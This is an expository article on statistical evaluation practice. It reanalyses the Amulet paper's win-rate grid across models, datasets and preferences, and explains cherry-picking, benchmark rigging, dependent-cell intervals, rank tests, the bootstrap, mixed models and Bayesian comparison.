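A method's share of best cells also depends on which cells the table includes. Equal weights balance the parts of a grid but don't reflect how many users want each preference. If nine in ten users asked for concise answers and hardly any asked for verbose ones, the two preferences would still count equally.

Authors can test only some models and preferences, so it matters how much the win rate would change under another reasonable choice. Amulet's paper allows an unusually direct check, because its appendix has a second grid as large as the first.

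### Eight preferences instead of four

In the appendix, Zhang and colleagues tested four more preferences (sycophantic, formal, pleasant and complex) on the same models and datasets. Amulet was best in 37 of these 64 cells (57.8%), LA in 21 (32.8%) and BS16 in 6 (9.4%). With its 48 wins in the main grid, Amulet was best in 85 of 128 cells overall (66%).

The next table splits Amulet's results by preference, with 16 cells in each row. The figures are recomputed from the printed scores, and the last column leaves out Llama-3.1-8B.

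| Preference | Alone in first place | Tied for first | Behind | Mean margin over LA | Margin on the other three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative | 15 | 0 | 1 | +0.054 | +0.028 |
| Sycophantic | 14 | 1 | 1 | +0.041 | +0.015 |
| Uplifting | 12 | 1 | 3 | +0.025 | +0.011 |
| Concise | 11 | 1 | 4 | +0.024 | +0.011 |
| Verbose | 7 | 1 | 8 | +0.019 | −0.003 |
| Pleasant | 7 | 2 | 7 | +0.008 | −0.003 |
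| Complex | 7 | 2 | 7 | +0.003 | −0.016 |
| Formal | 6 | 1 | 9 | −0.006 | −0.016 |

There are 70 ways to choose four preferences from these eight. If we count ties as the paper does, Amulet's share ranges from 47% to 86% depending on the choice. The four preferences in the main text give 75%, and only eight to ten of the 70 choices would have given a higher figure (the exact number depends on how the paper resolved a few ties). Replacing verbose with sycophantic would have raised the share to 86%.

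The paper discloses all of this. The main text says that four of the eight preferences are in the appendix, and the appendix names the models and preferences on which Amulet did less well. But the introduction loosely describes the 75% as an average over "all the experimental settings", and a reader who stops there won't learn about the 57.8%.

### One model supplies much of the result

Amulet was best in all 32 cells that used Llama-3.1-8B. Without that model, its win rate over the eight preferences falls from 66% to 55% (53 of 96 cells). In the appendix grid, Amulet and LA were each best in 21 of the 48 cells that used the other three models, and LA's mean score was 0.005 higher (recomputed).

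Llama-3.1-8B affects the margins even more. It accounts for about 71% of Amulet's total margin over LA in the main grid and 88% over all eight preferences. These are the recomputed results for each model, with each row covering 32 cells.

| Underlying model | Alone in first place | Tied for first | Behind | Mean margin over LA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0 | 0 | +0.074 |
| Llama-2-7B | 22 | 2 | 8 | +0.014 |
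| Mistral-7B | 13 | 5 | 14 | +0.003 |
| Qwen2-7B | 12 | 2 | 18 | −0.006 |

Amulet's results are weakest on these three other models with the formal, pleasant and complex preferences. It is alone in first place in only 8 of those 36 cells, and 7 of those 8 use Llama-2-7B.

With Llama-2-7B, the result depends almost entirely on the dataset. LA scored higher than Amulet in all eight cells that used HelpSteer. In the 24 cells that used the other three datasets, Amulet ranked first alone in 22 and tied for first in two. Amulet's share of first places with this model would therefore be 0% if HelpSteer were the only dataset tested and at least 92% if it were left out.

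Zhang and colleagues also tested four models of other sizes, using the main text's preferences. Amulet was best in all eight cells with Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B, but in only four of eight with two models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer. They ran these tests only on Personal, the dataset where Amulet's average lead over LA is largest in the main grid (0.049, compared with 0.024 on the other three, recomputed). Amulet might have done less well at these sizes on HelpSteer.

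A method with uneven results like these can still be good. The results can show where it works, which is often more useful to know than the overall percentage. Someone who runs Llama-3.1-8B has good evidence for choosing Amulet over LA, at least if they trust the reward model.

The pattern can also suggest why a method fails. When Zhang and colleagues asked Qwen2-7B for complex answers, Amulet scored below Base on all four datasets. Amulet's strength may be too high for this model. Chat models may also already write formally and pleasantly, leaving little for Amulet to amplify, and Base does score higher on those two preferences than on the other six. But this wouldn't explain the poor results for complex answers, where Base scores much lower.

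### How far selection alone can go

Nothing in Amulet's paper suggests that its authors chose preferences based on the results they gave. But readers usually can't tell from a finished table whether this happened, so it helps to know how much such selection can improve a method's results.

In *The UCR Time Series Archive*, Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) tested this with a method they knew was bad. Their archive then held 85 public time-series datasets, and the task was to classify each series by finding the most similar one in a training set. The standard baseline compares whole series. Their method, FQT, did the same after discarding the first quarter of each series.

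They then wrote a mock results section using real results from 20 datasets, and FQT had a lower error rate than the baseline on every one. If a win requires an improvement of at least one percentage point, FQT won on 19 datasets in the full archive and lost or drew on 66. One of the 20 reported gains was smaller than that. The largest gain in the mock report was 6.8 points, while accuracy fell by 23 points on one of the omitted datasets.

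Dau and colleagues chose a method so crude that reviewers would probably reject it, but they argue that many more plausible methods would also show small gains on a few datasets and larger losses on most. From about 2006 to 2011, researchers who wanted the archive had to pledge informally to test on all of it, but some still used only part. Dau and colleagues suspect that some of them left out the citation to avoid drawing attention to the broken pledge.

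It might seem that a large table would protect against selection. Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, show that it can make matters worse. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and that its margin on each dataset is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An honest author who reports n datasets can claim significance at the 5% level (in a one-sided test) if

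average margin > 1.645 / √n

Suppose a dishonest author tests many datasets and reports only the best third. Selection gives that third an average margin of about 1.09, however many datasets there are. But the average needed to claim a win falls as the table grows, from 0.74 with 5 reported datasets to 0.52 with 10 and 0.23 with 50. Reporting the better half is also enough once there are many datasets, because its average margin is about 0.80.

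This calculation overstates how much an author could change the result by choosing preferences, because the cells of a grid like Amulet's aren't independent and leaving out a whole preference gives less control than leaving out single cells. But it does show that selection can skew the result even in a grid as large as 64 cells.

Komiyama and Maehara also compared two real classifiers, logistic regression and gradient-boosted trees, on 66 datasets. The trees were better on average, but reporting only the five datasets that most favored logistic regression made it look significantly better, with a p-value of about 0.003.

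They propose that an inspector rerun the comparison on a fresh random sample of datasets and check whether the average margin is significantly smaller than the published one. With samples of five datasets, this check detected the selection in 959 of 1,000 trials. The inspector doesn't need to know how many datasets the author tried and discarded. Amulet's appendix can serve as a rough check of this kind. Amulet's mean margin over LA is 0.012 in the appendix, compared with 0.030 in the main grid. But the appendix preferences aren't a random sample, so the drop doesn't show why the authors divided the preferences as they did.

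### Many small choices

Selection can be unintentional. Boulesteix and Eugster (2018), in *A plea for neutral comparison studies in computational sciences*, point out that over twelve years hundreds of papers on classifying gene-activity data each proposed a new method, and almost all claimed that it outperformed the existing ones. Those claims can't all have been true. Some researchers look for a dataset on which their method wins. Others keep adjusting the method until it suits the datasets they happen to be using, which is harder to notice because trial and error is a normal part of research.

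Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much freedom such choices allow. They reanalyzed a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, changing four things:

- the datasets (all 18, or one of eight groups of 8 to 10, such as those with the most patients)
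- the performance measure (two options)
- the treatment of runs that failed to produce a result (four options)
- the rule for combining datasets (mean score, median score, mean rank, or number of first places)

This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 analyses, each of which a researcher could have defended. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one analysis, and four more ranked second at best. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked third at best. Ten methods came last or joint last in at least one analysis.

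No honest researcher would try all 288 analyses, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated a milder process. Starting from the original analysis, they changed one choice at a time and kept whichever option gave a particular method its best rank. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 analyses, and only two methods needed more than two changes. A researcher could easily make two such changes while believing each one was an improvement.

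The performance measure and the datasets usually affected the ranking more than the combining rule did, and the treatment of failed runs mattered least. So authors who check several combining rules but only one set of datasets have probably tested the less important choice. But there were exceptions, and the largest change from altering a single option came from replacing the mean with the median.

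The range would probably be narrower for Amulet's grid than for this study, where the groups of datasets were small and deliberately different from one another and many of the 13 methods performed similarly. No choice of cells from Amulet's grid would put Base first, because it is never the sole best method in any cell.

### Choosing a small grid that gives the same ranking

Other research selects datasets to save money. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, asked whether a few well-chosen datasets can rank methods in nearly the same order as a whole benchmark. They selected the datasets using only descriptions of them, such as their size or subject, and not the benchmark results.

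One of their strategies, called farthest-first, starts with the most unusual dataset and repeatedly adds the one least similar to those already chosen. Another sorts the datasets into clusters and takes a typical member of each. They compared these and other strategies with random choice on three benchmarks. The table shows how many datasets a typical strategy needed for a rank correlation of 0.90 with the full benchmark, where 1 means an identical order. For the cautious figure, the lower end of the 95% range over repeated trials also had to reach 0.90.

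| Benchmark | Full size | Needed on average | Needed to be cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time series | 112 datasets, 35 methods | 5 | 11 |
| Text embeddings | 57 tasks, 31 models | 5.5 | 12 |
| Recommender systems | 30 datasets, 9 models | 15 | more than 20 |

The better strategies clearly beat random choice for time series and text, but none gave a better rank correlation than random choice for recommender systems. Gusev and Zaytsev conclude that selection helps only when the descriptions capture what makes one method do better than another.

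A subset that preserves the overall order may still rank the wrong model first. On the text benchmark, farthest-first preserved the whole ranking better than random choice but did worse on mean reciprocal rank, which usually depends on where the true best model is ranked. Farthest-first averaged about 0.44 on this measure across subset sizes, compared with 0.64 for random choice (recomputed). First place matters most for a table that mainly reports the share of best cells.

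These results support choosing varied datasets over similar ones, but they don't show that Amulet's four are enough. Even the easier benchmarks needed 11 or 12 datasets for a dependable ranking. Repeating the study for personalized alignment would also be hard, because that area has no large shared benchmark to use as the reference.

### Training on the test

Authors can also keep the grid fixed and fit the method to it. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* covers the extreme case, in which a developer trains a model on the test questions. The table compares the earlier figures for the 24-task benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, with those for MMLU. Each figure is the median number of tasks a developer would have to train on to put a model in first place.

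| Rule for combining tasks | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean pairwise win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

The mean score is easy to manipulate because a large gain on one task can offset small deficits on many others. Suppose a model averages 0.60 over 57 subjects and the leader averages 0.75. To catch up, the model has to gain 57 × 0.15 = 8.55 points. If training adds 0.5 on each of its weakest subjects, 18 subjects are enough. Under mean pairwise win rate, a perfect score on a subject can only rank the model first on it, however large the gain, so a model from the middle of the table has to improve on most subjects.

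The medians include many weak models that no developer would try to promote. The danger is greater for strong models. Three of the 22 models (14%) could each take first place under the mean score after training on at most five MMLU subjects. Under mean pairwise win rate, only one model (5%) could, and it must be the existing leader.

The calculation assumes that training gives a perfect score on every chosen task and changes nothing elsewhere. In practice, leaked questions may help only partly and may make the model worse at other tasks, so a developer would probably need more tasks than the calculation suggests. Resistance to this kind of manipulation is only one consideration. HELM's 2025 edition switched from mean pairwise win rate to mean score, partly because win rates depend on which models are compared.

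The study doesn't cover the share of best cells, but we can apply the same reasoning to Amulet's main grid. A new method that starts with no wins would have to take 25 of the 48 cells Amulet wins, or 39% of the grid, to lead the table, because each cell it takes also reduces Amulet's count. A method that works during generation, such as LA, can't train on the test questions, but developers can tune its settings on them, which is a weaker way to get the same advantage.

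### Fixing the grid and reporting it

The simplest protection is to choose the models, datasets and preferences before running the comparison and write down the rule for choosing them. Boulesteix and Eugster recommend defining the domain of interest and then sampling datasets from it. For preferences, authors could collect users' most common style requests from a public set of conversations and draw eight at random. For models, they could take the most widely used open model from each of several developers, in two sizes, since rankings can reverse with model size. Nießl and colleagues note that readers of a finished study can't check when its authors made their choices, so a dated public plan would be worth the small effort.

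A selection rule can exclude models, datasets or preferences for practical reasons. Dau and colleagues praise a paper that used only 17 datasets from their archive and explained that its method was slow and those datasets were small. They are less sympathetic when a paper cites a lack of space, because a single scatter plot can show any number of datasets. By the same standard, an alignment paper with results for eight preferences should give the combined figure for all eight in its abstract, even if half of the table's cells are in an appendix.

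Authors should then break the results down by model, by dataset and by preference. Zhang and colleagues do this for models and preferences but not for datasets. In the main grid, Amulet's share is 62.5% on HelpSteer, 75% on Truthful QA and 81.3% on both Personal and UltraChat (recomputed).

It also helps to recalculate the overall share with one item left out at a time. Here are the results for the main grid, where the overall share is 75%.

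| Axis | Amulet's share when one item is left out |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B 66.7%, Llama-2-7B 75.0%, Mistral-7B 77.1%, Qwen2-7B 81.3% |
| Preference | creative 68.8%, uplifting 72.9%, concise 75.0%, verbose 83.3% |
| Dataset | Personal 72.9%, UltraChat 72.9%, Truthful QA 75.0%, HelpSteer 79.2% |

Amulet stays well ahead of every other method in all twelve cases, so its first place in this grid doesn't depend on any one model, preference or dataset. Each share also has its own margin of error. This check doesn't cover preferences outside the grid, such as the four in the appendix. It can also miss what happens in particular combinations, such as Llama-2-7B with HelpSteer, so authors should print every cell as well.

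Readers who know what they need can replace the equal weights with their own:

weighted share = sum over cells of (weight × 1 if the method is best, or 0 if not)

The weights must add up to 1. Suppose a company runs Qwen2-7B, and 60% of its users want concise answers while 40% want formal ones. On that model, Amulet is best in three of the four concise cells and none of the four formal ones, so its weighted share is 0.6 × 75% + 0.4 × 0% = 45%. Amulet's weighted margin over LA is −0.007, slightly in LA's favor. If the company ran Llama-3.1-8B instead, Amulet's share would be 100% and its margin +0.049.

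Authors can also publish a weighted figure if they have evidence about what users want. They should fix the weights before seeing any results, because otherwise they could adjust them until their method wins.

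## How uncertain the percentage is

As a description of the 64 cells that Zhang and colleagues tested, Amulet's 75% has no margin of error. It becomes uncertain when someone uses it to predict a result that isn't in the table, and the size of the uncertainty depends on what they want to predict. (Unless a source is named, the intervals and tests below are recomputed from the printed scores. Shares count ties as the paper does.)

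The effect of testing the same cells with new prompts is the easiest to predict. Only cells with small margins could have a different winner. If the differences between prompts have a standard deviation of 0.15, as assumed earlier, Amulet would usually gain or lose at most three cells, or about 5 percentage points.

Most readers want to know how well a method will work for their own model, dataset or preference. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites an argument by Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) that benchmark results alone measure, at best, performance on one evaluation dataset, and that stronger claims need further assumptions. For Amulet's table, the most important assumption is that its four models resemble the ones readers will use.

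The usual formula for the uncertainty of a percentage is

95% interval = share ± 1.96 × √( share × (1 − share) / n )

With a share of 0.75 and n = 64, this gives a 95% interval of 64% to 86%. Such intervals should contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies, but intervals computed this way do so only if the cells are independent, like 64 separate coin tosses.

### Cells that share a model

The cells in Amulet's grid are not independent. Its shares on the four models are 100%, 75%, 68.8% and 56.2%, so knowing which model a cell uses helps predict who won it. If every cell had the same 75% chance of a win, shares based on 16 cells each would have a standard deviation of 10.8 points. The actual standard deviation is 18.4 points. The variance is therefore 2.9 times as large, so the 64 cells carry about as much information as 22 independent ones.

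A simple remedy is to treat each model's share as a single observation:

95% interval = mean of the shares ± t × (standard deviation of the shares) / √(number of models)

The multiplier t is 3.18 for four models. It is larger than 1.96 because four numbers give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The interval is 75% ± 29 points, or 46% to 104%. The top of that range is impossible, and the bottom is below 50%, roughly the share Amulet would get if it were no better than LA.

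The same calculation works for datasets and preferences, and for margins as well as shares.

| What the interval treats as a random sample | Amulet's share | Amulet's mean margin over LA |
|---|---|---|
| The 64 cells, all independent | 64% to 86% | +0.019 to +0.042 |
| The four datasets | 61% to 89% | +0.006 to +0.054 |
| The four preferences | 46% to 104% | +0.005 to +0.056 |
| The four models | 46% to 104% | −0.031 to +0.092 |

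There is fairly good evidence that Amulet's average lead over LA would hold on other datasets with the same models, but much weaker evidence that it would hold on other models.

The appendix grid, which uses four other preferences, provides a rough test of these intervals. Amulet's 57.8% there is outside the first interval but inside the one for preferences. Even allowing for sampling error in both grids, two sets of 64 independent cells would differ by this much only about 4% of the time.

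All these intervals describe an average over many models, datasets or preferences. A company installing one new model faces more uncertainty, because that model could be far from the average. The interval for a single new model uses the standard deviation multiplied by √(1 + 1/4) instead of divided by √4. For Amulet's share, the resulting range runs from 10% to well past 100%, which is too wide to be a useful prediction.

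### What is wrong with a t interval here

The t interval assumes that the models' shares follow a bell curve, but shares can't exceed 100%, and one of the four is already at 100%. A common fix is to convert each share to log-odds, calculate the interval and convert back. Since the log-odds of 100% are infinite, we first have to add half a win and half a loss to each model. The interval then runs from 28% to 98%. It no longer includes impossible values, but the change of scale has moved the lower end by 18 points, and four models are too few to show which scale is better.

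The formula also assumes that the models are a random sample from the population of interest. Two of these four are Llama models, and all four have 7 or 8 billion parameters. No interval calculated from them can account for the possibility that much larger models behave differently.

Amulet's average margin is positive on every model (0.087, 0.025, 0.007 and 0.003), yet the t interval for the margins includes zero. This is largely because the margin on Llama-3.1-8B is so big that it raises the standard deviation proportionally more than the mean. The p-value, the chance of a result at least this extreme if the true average were zero, is about 0.21. If the margin on Llama-3.1-8B had been only 0.03, the p-value would have been about 0.09, so a worse result for Amulet would have looked like stronger evidence. An interval that includes zero is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the two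 methods are equal, since it mostly reflects having only four models.

### Testing wins and losses

The simplest way to compare two methods is the sign test, which drops ties and checks the wins against tosses of a fair coin. Amulet beat LA in 45 cells and lost in 16. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven with probability about 0.0003.

We can also apply the sign test to whole models. Amulet won more cells than it lost on all four: 16 to 0 on Llama-3.1-8B, 12 to 4 on Llama-2-7B, 8 to 5 on Mistral-7B and 9 to 7 on Qwen2-7B. Four tosses of a fair coin all land on the same side one time in eight, so the p-value is 0.125, the lowest that four models can give. A sign test over models needs at least six of them to be able to reach the 5% level.

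The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the margins. It leaves out cells with a margin of zero, ranks the rest from the smallest margin to the largest regardless of direction, and adds up the ranks of the wins and of the losses separately. If the methods were equal, the two totals should be similar. In Amulet's grid, the ranks of the losses add up to only 241 out of 1,891, because most losses were by 0.01. That gives a p-value of about 4 in 10 million. Over four models, the smallest possible p-value is again 0.125.

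The Wilcoxon test is usually better at detecting real differences than the sign test, but it needs the additional assumption that the differences between the two methods have a symmetric distribution (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015, *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*). Amulet's margins over LA are lopsided, with a largest win of 0.16 and a largest loss of 0.03, so the sign test is the safer choice for this grid.

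### Friedman and Nemenyi

Researchers who compare more than two methods often begin with the Friedman test, which checks whether all of them could be equally good. *MARS* (2026), a paper on rank statistics, gives the formula, with N for the number of cells, k for the number of methods and R for each method's average rank:

Friedman statistic = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ sum of R² − k(k + 1)² / 4 ]

If the methods were equally good, their average ranks would all be close to the middle rank and the statistic would be small. For Amulet's 64 cells and five methods it is about 184, well above the 9.5 needed for significance at the 5% level. This shows very little, because Base comes last in nearly every cell and nobody thought it was as good as Amulet.

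The Nemenyi test then looks for the pairs that differ. Two methods count as different if the gap between their average ranks exceeds a critical difference:

critical difference = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6N) )

For five methods at the 5% level, q is 2.73, so the critical difference is 0.76 ranks. Amulet's average rank is 1.54 and LA's is 1.85, a gap of 0.31, so they aren't significantly different. BS16 and Pref, with a gap of 0.64, aren't either. The other eight pairs differ significantly.

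With models as the unit, N is 4 and the critical difference rises to 3.05. Ranking the methods by their mean score gives the same order on all four models: Amulet, LA, BS16, Pref, Base. The average ranks are then 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Even with this perfect agreement, only Amulet and Base are far enough apart to count as different. *MARS* describes the Nemenyi test as conservative and says it often misses real differences when there are few datasets. The 3.05 threshold is also only approximate, because Benavoli and colleagues give the formula behind it for more than ten datasets.

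Papers often show the outcome in a critical difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and joins those that don't differ significantly. Berta and colleagues add these diagrams to their win rates. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues report that the diagrams are now ubiquitous in time-series classification research, and that authors increasingly use the Wilcoxon test instead of the Nemenyi test to decide which methods to join.

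Benavoli and colleagues point out that the Friedman test assumes the cells are independent. The critical difference of 0.76 is therefore too small for generalizing to new models.

### The objection to mean-rank tests

On the same 64 cells, the sign test gives strong evidence that Amulet beats LA, but the Nemenyi test finds no significant difference. Benavoli and colleagues explain how this can happen. The Nemenyi test is a mean-rank test whose threshold grows with the number of methods in the table. Going from two methods to five raises k(k + 1)/6 from 1 to 5, which more than doubles the threshold even before q increases.

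They simulated five algorithms. B was better than A by 1.5 standard deviations on average, and the other three were far better than both. On 20 datasets, the sign test detected the difference between A and B 94% of the time, and the mean-rank test detected it 4.6% of the time. The three extra algorithms rarely ranked between A and B, so they barely changed the gap in mean ranks but raised the mean-rank test's threshold for significance.

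The opposite error is also possible. In another of their examples, A beats B on ten datasets and loses to B on the other ten, by the same amount each time. No pairwise test would find a difference between them. But three more algorithms can be added to the comparison, with results that make A's average rank 2 and B's 3.5. The gap of 1.5 exceeds the test's threshold of 1.4, so the difference between two evenly matched algorithms counts as significant.

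Both kinds of change can occur with Amulet and LA. The last row of this table uses the invented version of Amulet from earlier, which scores 0.01 lower than the original in every cell.

| Methods in the table | Gap between Amulet and LA | Critical difference | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amulet and LA | 0.45 | 0.25 | yes |
| All five | 0.31 | 0.76 | no |
| All five and the weaker version of Amulet | 0.96 | 0.94 | yes |

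Amulet's and LA's own scores are identical in all three rows.

Benavoli and colleagues found the same thing with real results. They compared two classifiers, naive Bayes and a variant called hidden naive Bayes, on 54 datasets, and repeated the comparison with each possible pair of other classifiers from a pool of five. The difference was significant with seven of the ten pairs. The Wilcoxon test gave a p-value of 0.0002 every time, because it uses only the scores of the two classifiers being compared.

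The Nemenyi test's threshold also has a logical problem. It comes from assuming that every ordering of the methods is equally likely, but researchers normally run the test only after the Friedman test has rejected that assumption.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend testing each pair with the sign test or the Wilcoxon test and then correcting for the number of pairs. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues would leave out the correction. With ten pairs, the simplest correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.005, and Amulet's lead over LA is still easily significant in the sign test over cells. But pairwise tests don't account for the dependence between cells that share a model.

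### Resampling models and datasets

The bootstrap is a way to calculate an interval without assuming a bell curve. It imitates the choice of a new grid by drawing repeatedly from the old one. For Amulet's table it would work like this:

1. Draw four models at random from the four in the grid, allowing repeats. One draw might be Mistral-7B twice, Qwen2-7B once and Llama-2-7B once.
2. Draw four datasets in the same way.
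3. Take the cells where the drawn models and datasets meet, with all four preferences, and count a cell as often as the draw repeats it. Calculate Amulet's share.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the shares.

Resampling only the models gives an interval of 61% to 92% for the win rate. Resampling both models and datasets widens it to about 55% to 95%. Resampling individual cells would make the interval too narrow, because it would treat the cells as independent.

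A bootstrap of four models can't show that Amulet would win more than half of the cells on new models, even though the first of these intervals lies entirely above one half. Every draw is an average of the four original shares, so it can't fall below the lowest of them, 56.2%. The interval would exclude one half even if Amulet won only 30% of the cells on the next model someone tried. The t interval is wider, which is appropriate with so few models.

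Berta and colleagues had the same difficulty when they bootstrapped the win rates in their benchmark of calibration methods. They resampled whole datasets in the three collections with at least 30 datasets, but individual combinations of dataset and model in the four collections with eight or fewer. The second procedure treats results that share a dataset as independent, so its intervals are probably too narrow.

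Another of their calculations shows how much the margin of error depends on the unit counted. Their best method reduced the average squared error of a classifier's probabilities by 0.0025 on 314 combinations from 30 datasets. They counted datasets (n = 30) and got a margin of error of ± 0.0047, so the gain could easily be zero. If they had counted combinations (n = 314) with the same spread, the margin would have been about ± 0.0015, and the gain would have looked clearly real.

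### Separating models, datasets and preferences

A model with crossed random effects makes it possible to generalize over all three at once. It splits the margin in each cell into parts:

margin = overall mean + model effect + dataset effect + preference effect + remainder

Each model, dataset and preference has one effect, which applies to all of its cells. The effects are "crossed" because every model appears with every dataset and every preference, and "random" because we treat them as draws from bell curves centred on zero. We estimate the width of each curve as a standard deviation. For Amulet's margin over LA, the estimates are 0.038 between models, 0.014 between datasets, 0.015 between preferences and 0.024 for the remainder.

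The standard error of the overall mean follows from these:

standard error = √( 0.038²/4 + 0.014²/4 + 0.015²/4 + 0.024²/64 ) = 0.022

The 95% interval for the average margin is about −0.03 to +0.09. That is almost the same as the t interval over models, because differences between models are by far the largest source of uncertainty.

The formula is also useful for planning a grid. Quadrupling the number of datasets to 16 would take 256 cells and lower the standard error only from 0.022 to 0.021. Increasing the number of models to 16 would lower it to 0.014, and the grid could stay at 64 cells if each model were tested in four cells instead of 16, covering each dataset once and each preference once. Some results would be missing, and comparing any two models would be harder. But this design is a much better use of the same effort for someone who wants to know whether a method works on models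 in general.

This simple version leaves out effects specific to one pairing of model and dataset, such as Amulet's consistent losses to LA with Llama-2-7B on HelpSteer. A fuller analysis would add an effect for each pairing, but it would be hard to estimate well because a standard deviation calculated from four models is very uncertain.

To model wins instead of margins, researchers usually use a logistic version, in which the effects add up to the log-odds that Amulet wins a cell.

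### Bayesian comparison with a zone of practical equivalence

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues summarize several objections to significance tests by Benavoli and others (2017). A p-value is the probability of the data if two methods are equal, while readers want the probability that the methods are equal given the data. With enough datasets, even a trivial difference becomes significant. A p-value also doesn't measure the size of a difference, so a method that is more accurate by 0.0001 on most tasks could have a tiny p-value.

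Bayesian methods can answer the reader's question more directly. Before seeing the results, the researcher decides which margins are too small to matter, a range called the zone of practical equivalence. The researcher then chooses a prior, a distribution that describes what they believed about the average margin before seeing the data, and combines it with the data to get an updated distribution called the posterior. Finally, they divide the posterior into three parts: one where the first method is better by a margin outside the zone, one where the second method is, and one where the difference is too small to matter.

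Here is the result for Amulet and LA, with a zone of ±0.01, the four models' margins as the data, and a flat prior, which favors no particular value.

| Prediction | Amulet better | Practically equal | LA better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many models | 82% | 12% | 6% |
| One new model | 67% | 12% | 21% |

These numbers are easier to act on than a p-value of 0.21. If the two methods cost the same, a user choosing between them should choose Amulet. The first row also shows about a one in five chance that the average gain is still negligible or negative.

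The 21% is probably too high. Amulet's unusually large margin on Llama-3.1-8B widens the bell curve, and because the curve is symmetric, it also extends further towards large losses, which no model in this grid showed.

The result depends on both the zone and the prior. With a zone of ±0.02, the first row becomes 69%, 27% and 4%. A prior that favored small differences between models would make the posterior narrower. If that prior were wrong, data from four models could do little to correct it. Authors should therefore report the result for more than one zone and prior. Benavoli and colleagues prefer Bayesian versions of the sign and Wilcoxon tests to the ordinary ones, but Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues wrote in 2023 that such methods didn't appear to have become widely used.

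### The best subgroup

Alongside the 75%, the introduction to *Amulet* reports "100% for the best LLM, and 93.8% for the best preference". Each is the highest of four figures, and the highest of several noisy figures tends to be too high. If Amulet's true share were 75% on every model and the 16 cells for each model were independent, the best of the four models would still show about 86% on average, and the worst about 64%.

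The 100% for Llama-3.1-8B is stronger evidence of a real difference than the 93.8% for the creative preference. If the true share were 75% in every group, at least one of four groups would reach 93.8% about 23% of the time, so the result for the creative preference could easily be luck. At least one would reach 100% only about 4% of the time, so Llama-3.1-8B probably does suit Amulet better than the other models do.

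Perfect scores are easier to find in smaller groups of cells. Amulet's grid has 16 combinations of model and preference, each with four cells. If a method's true win rate were 75% throughout the grid, it would win all four cells in at least one combination 99.8% of the time.

The usual interval formula also fails for a perfect score. It gives a margin of error of zero, but 16 wins don't prove that Amulet can never lose. An exact calculation for 16 wins in 16 independent cells gives an interval of 79% to 100%.

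One way to correct for picking the best group is to pull each group's share towards the overall average:

adjusted share = overall share + w × (group's share − overall share)

w = 1 − (variance expected from chance) / (variance observed between groups)

If chance could explain all the differences between groups, w would be zero and every group would get the overall share. For the four models, chance alone would give a standard deviation of 10.8 points, and the observed standard deviation is 18.4, so w is about 0.65. With this adjustment, Llama-3.1-8B drops from 100% to 91%, and Qwen2-7B rises from 56% to 63%. The preferences happen to have the same spread as the models, so w is the same, and the share for creative drops from 93.8% to 87%. These adjustments are rough because w is estimated from only four groups.

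New data are a better check than any adjustment. Amulet also won all 16 appendix cells that used Llama-3.1-8B, so its perfect score on that model was not a fluke of the four preferences in the main text. For the creative preference, the only other evidence in the paper comes from the four models of other sizes, all tested on Personal, and Amulet was best on three of them.
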